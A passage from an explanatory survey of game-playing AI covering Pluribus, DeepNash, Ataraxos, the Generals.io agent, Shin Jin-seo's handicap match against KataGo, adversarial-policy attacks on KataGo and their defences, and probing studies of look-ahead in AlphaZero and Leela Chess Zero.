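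Brown et al. report that Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, was 100 chips, so the program won about 4.8 chips per hand. Results normally vary far more than that from hand to hand, so the researchers used a method that estimates how much of each result came from luck, such as the cards dealt, and subtracts it.

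Even after this correction, the standard error was 25 thousandths of a big blind. The measured win rate was therefore 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a program that only broke even would do at least that well in about 3% of such experiments. This is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Ferguson lost 25. Their average loss was 32, with a standard error of 15, so Pluribus came out ahead, as it had in the first experiment.

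Pluribus searched during play but did not adapt to individual opponents. If Elias folded too often one evening, the program did not exploit that the next. It must have bluffed at a reasonable rate across many situations, because professionals with thousands of hands to study would otherwise probably have made money from its bluffs. But the win rate covers every kind of decision, so it does not measure the bluffs separately.

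Pluribus's play can also be used to check professional opinion. Many experts advise against *limping* (entering a hand by just matching the big blind), except for the player who has already put in the small blind. Pluribus limped early in its training but largely stopped as self-play went on. Experts also dislike the *donk bet*, in which a player who merely called in one round opens the next by betting, but Pluribus made this bet much more often than professionals do.

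### DeepNash and a recorded bluff

In Stratego, players move pieces with hidden ranks and try to capture the enemy's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the Marshal, the strongest, if it attacks first.

DeepMind's DeepNash, trained with regularised Nash dynamics, played 50 ranked games of Stratego against expert humans on the website Gravon in April 2022. It won 42, which placed it third on the site's all-time list. DeepNash also bluffed its opponents. In one game, it chased a piece of rank 8 with a Scout, a very weak piece. The human apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal and led it towards a Spy, which attacked the Scout and lost.

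A Scout can move any number of squares in a straight line, while other movable pieces can move only one. A long move would have revealed the piece's identity, so DeepNash moved it like a stronger piece. The bluff worked because the opponent inferred that it was one. Like the penalty kickers who fooled goalkeepers, DeepNash could have learned to play this way without representing that inference.

The developers chose this example because it was striking, so it shows that DeepNash could bluff successfully but not how often its bluffs worked. A good record on one website also doesn't show that DeepNash could beat the best players in the world. The researchers who built the next major Stratego program described it as falling short of top human level.

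### Ataraxos

That program was Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned Stratego without human games. This revised version of the Stratego paper discussed earlier appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Ataraxos has two networks that learn to play, because arranging pieces and moving them are different tasks. The *setup network* fills the squares one at a time, giving a probability for each type of piece that could go there. The *move network* chooses the moves. Games start from the setup network's arrangements, and their results train both networks together.

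In one test, the researchers replaced the learned setups with random ones, and the program's rating rose more slowly. This was partly because random setups are weak, and partly because the move network trained only against opponents that placed their pieces at random, so it learned bad assumptions about where opponents keep them.

To keep learning stable, the researchers used the damping described earlier, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and later reducing both. They also trained the move network only on moves whose results were much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about two and a half times faster and, to their surprise, produced a stronger program.

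A third network, the *belief network*, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on games the finished program played against itself, using the true pieces as the right answers. People arrange and move their pieces differently from the program, so the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to make it less dependent on familiar positions.

During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

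1. The belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each move it could make, the program plays out continuations from these imagined positions, using its own move network for both sides.
3. It stops after a set number of moves and averages the value estimates of the positions it has reached.
4. It makes moves with higher averages more likely, using one step of magnetic mirror descent, and then draws its move from the new probabilities.

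The last step applies the training method once more to a single decision. It keeps the choice partly random, so an opponent cannot simply deduce what the pieces are by working out the highest-valued move. Against human experts, Ataraxos ran 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves before each decision and took about 1.26 seconds on average.

The main training run took a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors and covered 163 million games. Training the belief network took another four days on four of the processors. The total cost was a few thousand dollars. The main run had about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash's training and used one thirtieth as many games.

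#### The match against Pim Niemeijer

The researchers then arranged 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and 15-time Dutch champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85% when a draw counts as half a win. Even the best Stratego players regularly lose because the game depends so heavily on risk and hidden information, and the researchers say nobody has won by such a margin at the highest level of human play.

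The program won 15 of the 16 decisive games. If the players were evenly matched, it would have had a 17 in 65,536 chance, or about 0.03%, of winning at least that many. This calculation treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer could change tactics from one game to the next.

The games took place over three weeks, to prevent fatigue and leave time for preparation. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout, as its archive of the games confirms, and Niemeijer knew this. A reliable trick found in the fifth game could have worked in the remaining 15. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped to develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program.

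This makes the result stronger evidence than a win over an unprepared opponent. It suggests that Ataraxos had no weakness that one of the best players in history could find and use within 20 games. A best-responding opponent might still find one, since exploitability is defined against the best possible counter-strategy, and three weeks of human study is a much weaker search for it.

Ataraxos also played as though its opponent were another Ataraxos. The belief network estimates which pieces Ataraxos would probably have in a given situation, and the simulated replies are those that Ataraxos would make. If an opponent always hid the Flag in a corner that the setup network rarely uses, the belief network would underestimate the chance that the Flag was there. Unless something during play revealed its location, the error would be as large in the twentieth game as in the first.

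Ataraxos is therefore strategic in computation, since engineers programmed it to account for another player's hidden pieces and possible replies before it moves. But it always models that player as itself, and it never built a model of Niemeijer in particular. A human who outwits an opponent often relies on knowledge of that opponent. Ataraxos won with moves that work against its own very strong play and also worked against Niemeijer's. Like the responder in Kuhn poker who bluffs at the equilibrium rate, it may have gained less from its opponent's mistakes than it could have.

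#### Other opponents and games

At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against attendees, winning 38 and losing 2. These opponents had a wider range of strengths and styles than Niemeijer alone, but less time to look for weaknesses.

The researchers used the same techniques to build a program for Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side. It is riskier than the full game and rewards bluffing more, including passing off strong pieces as weak ones. The program played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans, all two-time Barrage world champions, and won every series. Sokota and colleagues also trained programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, but tested those against other programs or published scores, not expert humans.

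### Generals.io and winning without search

In Generals.io, two players spread their armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory, plus a scoreboard showing both sides' total land and army. Each turn lasts half a second, and both players move at once. A player can feint at one flank while sending another force around through the unseen part of the map.

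*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent played both sides with its current network and learned only from wins and losses. At first it made no progress, because a random player almost never finds the enemy general. The researchers solved this by starting the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and widening the gap in stages as the agent improved.

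The finished agent played on the game's public ladder for two months, ranking first in all ten weekly standings and winning 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67. It also beat shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating in that period, 32–18, which is much weaker evidence of an advantage. The agent did not learn during these games, so Mithraaaa could look for weaknesses in the same opponent across 256 games.

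The agent was trained without anything like AlphaStar's league. Instead of the latest network, the researchers deployed a running average of its weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which they think preserved responses to older styles of play. At the end of training, the averaged network was 32 Elo points stronger than the latest one. Averaging may provide some of the benefit of keeping old opponents around, and it takes much less computation. AlphaStar may still have needed its league, because StarCraft is a far more complicated game and DeepMind found that adding exploiters made the main agents stronger.

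The Generals.io agent also played without search, picking each move directly from its network on a laptop. The programs that have done well against experts differ widely in this and other respects:

| Program | Learned from human games | Opponents in self-play | Search during matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Earlier versions of itself | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | No | Current and past versions | No |
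| AlphaStar | Yes | League with exploiters | No |
| Pluribus | No | Current version | Yes |
| DeepNash | No | Current version | No |
| Ataraxos | No | Current version | Yes |
| Generals.io agent | No | Current version | No |

Match scores alone do not show whether an agent searches ahead before it moves, which is listed in the last column. Ataraxos examines 1,000 continuations before it moves and the Generals.io agent examines none, yet both beat the best players in their games. A "No" in that column does not rule out that the network has learned some form of planning of its own.

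The Generals.io paper describes deception as part of what makes the game rich, but the win record does not separate the effect of feints from that of good timing or efficient expansion.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu and trained by self-play. Shin lost the first game, on 17 July 2026, and won the next two. After the second game, the South Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

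Shin had a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones before KataGo's first move. KataGo, as White, also received only half a point for going second, whereas Morse puts fair compensation in an even game at about 7.5 points. Together these terms were worth about 18 points to Shin.

The time limits also favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours plus 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. According to Morse, the organisers also seem to have left out some settings that would have made KataGo more aggressive in a handicap game.

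A human victory was still unlikely on these terms. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals when it gives them the same two-stone handicap. Before the match, people in the Go world thought even one win for Shin would be a success, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The site also reports that Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. That percentage presumably came from a Go program, and a self-play program estimates the chance of winning if both sides continue to play as it does. Professionals lose about nine in ten such games to FineArt, so the estimate is a poor forecast for a human player.

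#### How the games went

KataGo's first move in the first game was a strange approach to a corner. In Morse's account, Shin took this as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit a human opponent, and so played too defensively. Shin then had to become too aggressive to make up for it, and started a losing fight in the centre. Morse also suspected at first that KataGo was using its special handicap mode, but that mode was apparently off, which made the move extremely unusual, and Morse could not explain it.

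The handicap mode would have been a real attempt to exploit a weaker opponent. According to Morse, KataGo learned it by playing games in which one copy had more simulations per move than the other, for example 800 against 50. The stronger copy could profit from risky moves that the weaker one was unlikely to refute. In a handicap game, KataGo can then play as if it had that kind of advantage. Even this mode treats a human opponent as a copy of KataGo with fewer simulations per move.

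In the second game, Shin chose an opening sequence called the flying knife, which fills much of one corner and so left KataGo less room to make up its deficit. The sequence is full of traps, but Shin had memorised the correct replies, partly by studying KataGo's own analysis. KataGo has no input indicating that its opponent is a human who may have memorised them. The game became much harder in the middle, and Shin later admitted to having expected to lose at one point, but won by 4.5 points.

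Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights and securing territory, and lost only about 7 points of the 18-point starting advantage. Morse doubts, with good reason, that Shin could also have kept an even game close, although 7 points is about the compensation the second player needs in an even game. Shin deliberately gave up some points to simplify the position, which the large lead made possible. Without that lead, Shin would probably have had to accept the kind of fighting that went so badly in the first game.

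Morse thought that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was much better at judging the resulting positions. This is an expert's inference from the moves, and a 20-second limit restricts how far a program can calculate, but it goes against the common assumption that a computer must win by calculating more. Morse also says that Shin did not use the known board patterns that KataGo misjudges.

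The match shows that the strongest human, given a two-stone start, could beat a restricted KataGo. It does not show that humans are as strong as the program, just as AlphaGo's 2016 victory did not show that its successors could give top professionals two stones. Morse expects the sponsors to hold another match next year, perhaps with the same handicap but with KataGo allowed to compute during its opponent's turn and use its handicap mode.

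## Tests by opponents trained to find weaknesses

Pim Niemeijer had 20 games and three weeks to find a weakness in Ataraxos. A learning program can search for one over far more games. Researchers freeze a strong player so that it stops learning, then train a new network to beat it. They call the frozen player the *victim* and the new network an *adversary* or *adversarial policy*. The adversary may play badly against other opponents because it is trained only to beat the victim.

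An adversary is an approximate best response, so its results set a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each side equally often, which makes the value of the game zero. An adversary that wins a fraction $p$ of its games then averages

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

If an adversary wins a fraction $p$ of its games against the victim, the victim's exploitability is at least $2p - 1$, because a perfect best response would do at least as well as the adversary. A 97% win rate gives a lower bound of 0.94, out of a possible 1. If training produces no winning adversary, the victim may be safe, or the training may have missed a weakness.

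A high win rate could also mean that the adversary has become the better player overall. To rule this out, researchers look for a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary.

### Simulated humanoids

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker learned to win by dropping to the ground and lying in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being tackled.

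As a control, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did much better against the adversary, although it did worse against ordinary blockers. Hiding the adversary would not have helped the runner if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, so it had been winning because its odd movements disrupted the network that controlled the runner.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that these humanoids performed below human level. The humanoids' weakness might therefore have reflected a lack of skill that more training would fix.

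### The first attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, except that whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Ataraxos models every opponent as itself, whereas this adversary modelled the particular player it faced. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

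The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions. They moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. It secured one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules used in the test, the stones stay, and the territory around them does not count for KataGo. KataGo, playing without search, passed while these stones were still on the board, and the adversary then passed and won. This happened in 247 of 250 test games. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about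 135 points, but it lost by 86.

KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring, so its losses were more than a quibble about rules. But the attack stopped working once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move, and the adversary lost every game after the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

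### Circular groups

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling them all. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called *eyes*, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. A *circular group* forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones.

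The second adversary won by getting KataGo to build a ring and then capturing it. In a typical game, the adversary made a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. Over the next hundred or more moves, the adversary surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. It usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

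The table shows results against KataGo without the patch. The last column applies the formula above.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The win rate in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even the low end is remarkable for such a weak player. The adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games, and it lost to one of the researchers, who is also a novice.

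In the spinning-top picture, a strong strategy generally beats those far below it, and KataGo's losses to this adversary are a clear exception. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues (2022) also used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary adapted. After training against versions that searched more, it set traps that took longer to close. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 before. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, and it failed in all five.

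Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo playing ordinary Go.

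The adversary also beat programs it had not trained against, although less reliably. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. People have since used circular attacks to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Why the programs misjudge a ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, posting as lightvector. The network may have learned something like the following rule: start anywhere in a group, follow it in every direction until it ends, and add up the liberties and eyes along the way. If the group forms a ring, the count keeps going around and includes the same liberties repeatedly, so the group looks very safe even when it is nearly dead. Wu estimated that such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to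 learn a better one.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the problem in KataGo's *activations*, the intermediate numbers its network computes when choosing a move. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one in which they had broken the ring by moving or recolouring one or two stones. The change barely affected the score and did not affect which groups were alive or which moves were best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

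The 26th of the network's roughly 40 layers produces 256 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. Two of these grids changed across the whole board when the researchers broke the ring. The same two differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on circular positions. As a check, the researchers made a similar change in a position where the ring was already broken, and the two grids showed nothing unusual.

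This fits Wu's explanation, because the network's evaluation depended on the ring itself even though nothing that mattered in the game had changed. But it does not show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. The researchers did not alter the two grids to see whether KataGo would then defend its ring. The error may also arise earlier, since the original and retrained networks began to diverge noticeably around layers 16 to 21.

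### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions containing rings of stones. Within six months, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 simulations per move. It still won by capturing rings, but built them at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

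Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of this training, or a different defence, would protect against newly trained adversaries. The table gives their main results. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier network it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's share of computation |
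|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of circular positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo five months later | Circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same | Circular | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| A different kind of network | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

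#### More training on circular positions

The new *gift attack* relied on *superko*, a Go rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position. The adversary reached a position in which KataGo gave up two stones unnecessarily and then had to capture one back. Superko made that recapture illegal, and a dead group of the adversary's came back to life.

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post that introduced the research, Wu wrote that similar shapes come up fairly often in real games and are usually harmless. KataGo's network takes the version of the rule in force as an input, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions did not change with the rule. The trick takes only two or three moves, so KataGo usually detects it with more search.

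In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer circular attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 version with larger, more elongated rings.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next took the version of KataGo that Wang's team had first attacked and alternated between training it and training an adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all earlier adversaries with modest search, but the latest one still won 42% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

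The researchers also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of its games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had some effect. However, the defended program was weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 simulations.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which mostly processes each point on the board using information from nearby points only. That could explain its trouble with large rings. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can use information from the whole board directly when processing each point. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go by self-play and estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 simulations per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

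The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 simulations per move. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations per move. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. The adversary's training used more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer's, which was brief, but the further training alone used less than the transformer's. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that always plays an opponent with the same habits may never have to learn how rings work.

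### Developments since these studies

ResTNet, a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers, gave better results on a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that it cut the chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, using 24 of the games from Wang and colleagues' study. The test used a known attack, and KataGo's first defence had also worked well against it until the adversary resumed training.

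KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was still vulnerable to circular attacks, so these improvements are no reason to assume that the new networks are safe from such attacks. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out.

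In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The number of possible cases is enormous because rings can differ in size, in the eyes they contain and in the state of the group inside, and each variation can change which side wins the fight.

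Attacks that need less computation might help to cover more of these cases. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. It is faster and does not depend on how the agent is built. If it worked for Go, it could supply a defence with many more examples.

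### A missing concept or a blind spot

One interpretation of these results is that the programs had learned a rule that gave the right answer for the groups that came up in self-play, rather than the concept of a living group. A player who understands that capturing a group means filling its liberties can see that a ring is in danger, however unusual its shape. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur could stop their circular attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring.

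Surviving an attack is not good evidence that a program has the concept either. During training, one of the second adversary's early attacks beat late versions of KataGo but did increasingly badly against a much earlier, weaker version. An expert who examined the games concluded that the early version had not detected the trap. It tended to make unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

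The other reading is that every finite player has blind spots, and researchers found these under conditions no human player has to face. The second adversary needed 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A frozen program also repeats its mistakes, whereas a professional who once lost a ring of stones would be more careful in the next game. Wu notes that some circular shapes confuse people too, at least until somebody explains them.

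The weakness was hard to find, which is a good reason not to call KataGo's ordinary play a fluke. A policy that wins almost every normal game against the best humans captures a great deal about Go. The second reading explains why KataGo kept losing to the same attack, since its weights were frozen and it could not learn from its defeats. But it does not explain why a superhuman player overlooked a danger that a novice could see, or why Pelrine could reproduce the attack by hand against programs with different weights.

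The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens after defensive training. Suppose researchers trained KataGo on some kinds of ring but not others, such as rings with a large eye or rings inside rings. If KataGo had learned what keeps a group alive, it should evaluate the unseen kinds about as well as it evaluates ordinary groups, and a new adversary should need an unrelated weakness. If it had learned only a list of exceptions, the new adversary should succeed with a kind of ring not on the list.

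Tseng and colleagues' experiments come close to this test, and most of the results support the missing-concept explanation. After nine rounds of training on rings, new adversaries still won with rings. The gift attack is an exception because it depended on a rare effect of the superko rule. The defences may also have included too few such positions, since KataGo's own training never devoted more than a few tenths of a percent of its games to them, although people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

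A fair comparison would also test humans against an adversary trained to beat them. A professional could not serve as the training opponent, because training takes thousands of games against a player that does not learn from them. Researchers could instead train the adversary against a network that imitates professionals, then have it play one game against each of many professionals who had never seen it. If the professionals also lost groups that a beginner could save, this kind of failure would not be unique to self-play programs.

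## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can learn from KataGo's defeats what its network gets wrong, but not how it chooses its usual moves. As with TD-Gammon 1.0, they cannot tell from play alone whether a network without search represents future moves or only applies rules of thumb, such as "put a knight where it attacks two pieces at once". They can now investigate this by reading and changing a network's activations, and much of this work has been on chess.

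### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A *probe* is a small formula trained to predict some fact, such as how safe a king is, from a network's activations alone. An accurate probe shows that the network holds the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for concepts such as the balance of pieces, king safety, threats and piece mobility in AlphaZero. They took their definitions from Stockfish 8, a traditional chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. Many of these concepts became easier to read from the network as training went on, and different concepts were readable at different depths. The most likely explanation is that these concepts are useful in the game, as with the joseki that AlphaGo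 Zero found for itself.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations that human play did not seem to contain, and picked out chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Four players are too few to measure the improvement reliably, but the concepts are probably not just quirks of one network, since studying them helped people.

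A concept such as king safety describes the current position, so neither study shows whether the network looks ahead.

### Look-ahead without search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally searches before it moves, but they switched the search off and studied only the network that proposes moves. That network alone still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to predict the results of searches run with an earlier network, so shortcuts to what a search would find would have helped it in training.

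The team used chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. A network that looks ahead should already represent the rook moving to h4 when it chooses the knight move.

Leela's design makes this easier to check. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, each with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers guessed that information about a future move would be stored on the square where the piece would land.

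The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

#### Changing one square

*Activation patching* runs a network on one position while replacing some of its activations with those from a slightly different position. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information the network used to choose its move. A small change in output is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

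Jenner and colleagues created the second position by moving, adding or removing a piece so that Leela's preferred move changed while the weaker network's output hardly did. The two positions therefore differed in a way that simple rules of thumb mostly miss.

They measured effects in *log odds*, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$. Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

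#### Cutting one connection

*Ablation* removes part of a network, usually by setting it to zero. A large effect shows that the output depends on that part, but the change may also have put the network into a state that did not occur in training. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of removing other parts.

In a transformer such as Leela, *attention heads* carry information between squares. Each head computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that determine how much information passes from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues found that one head, in layer 12, often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where the network needed it to choose a move.

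Setting that single weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Of these, 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. In the example, a rook head could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. They left open the connection to the square it would move from, so the network could still represent the move but not what followed from it. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct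 move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

#### Reading the third move

Finally, the team trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, using activations from layer 12. A sufficiently powerful probe might compute the answer from the position itself, so they also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it was right only 15% of the time.

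These results are convincing because the methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The probe shows that the network represents the third move, and the interventions show that the network's choice of move depends on information stored at the third move's square. Following a rule of thumb about knights on g6 would not obviously require information on h4.

#### What the tests leave open

The puzzles are a selected sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't describe the algorithm it uses.

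There is also much less evidence that the network represents the opponent's reply. Replacing activations on the second move's landing square had no comparable effect, even when that square differed from the first move's. The researchers suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter, or that losing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Either could be true, but looking ahead in chess means considering the opponent's replies as well as one's own next move.

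### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could still read the seventh move's landing square more accurately than from a random network, but its accuracy was low. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth after three replies by the opponent, seems to be near the limit of what the network represents.

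The network relied on future moves to different degrees depending on which moves landed on the same square. Cruz sorted the puzzles by this pattern and found that no single mechanism explained them all. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the first piece and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When all three landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The importance of some heads also depended on whether checkmate was near.

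This could mean that the network has several specialised ways of looking ahead, or that in some positions it spreads the work over many heads, so altering one at a time wouldn't reveal it. The result is evidence against a search procedure that works the same way in every position, like the one engineers wrote for AlphaZero.

Cruz also found that probes could read the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, although patching them had no significant direct effect. So the network holds information about the opponent's replies, but it is still unclear whether its choice depends on that information.

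The original study followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz used 609 puzzles to test whether the network represents more than one. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the first move of the alternative, as would be expected if it represented both. This comes closer to showing that the network compares options than anything in the original study.

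### Solutions that later layers override

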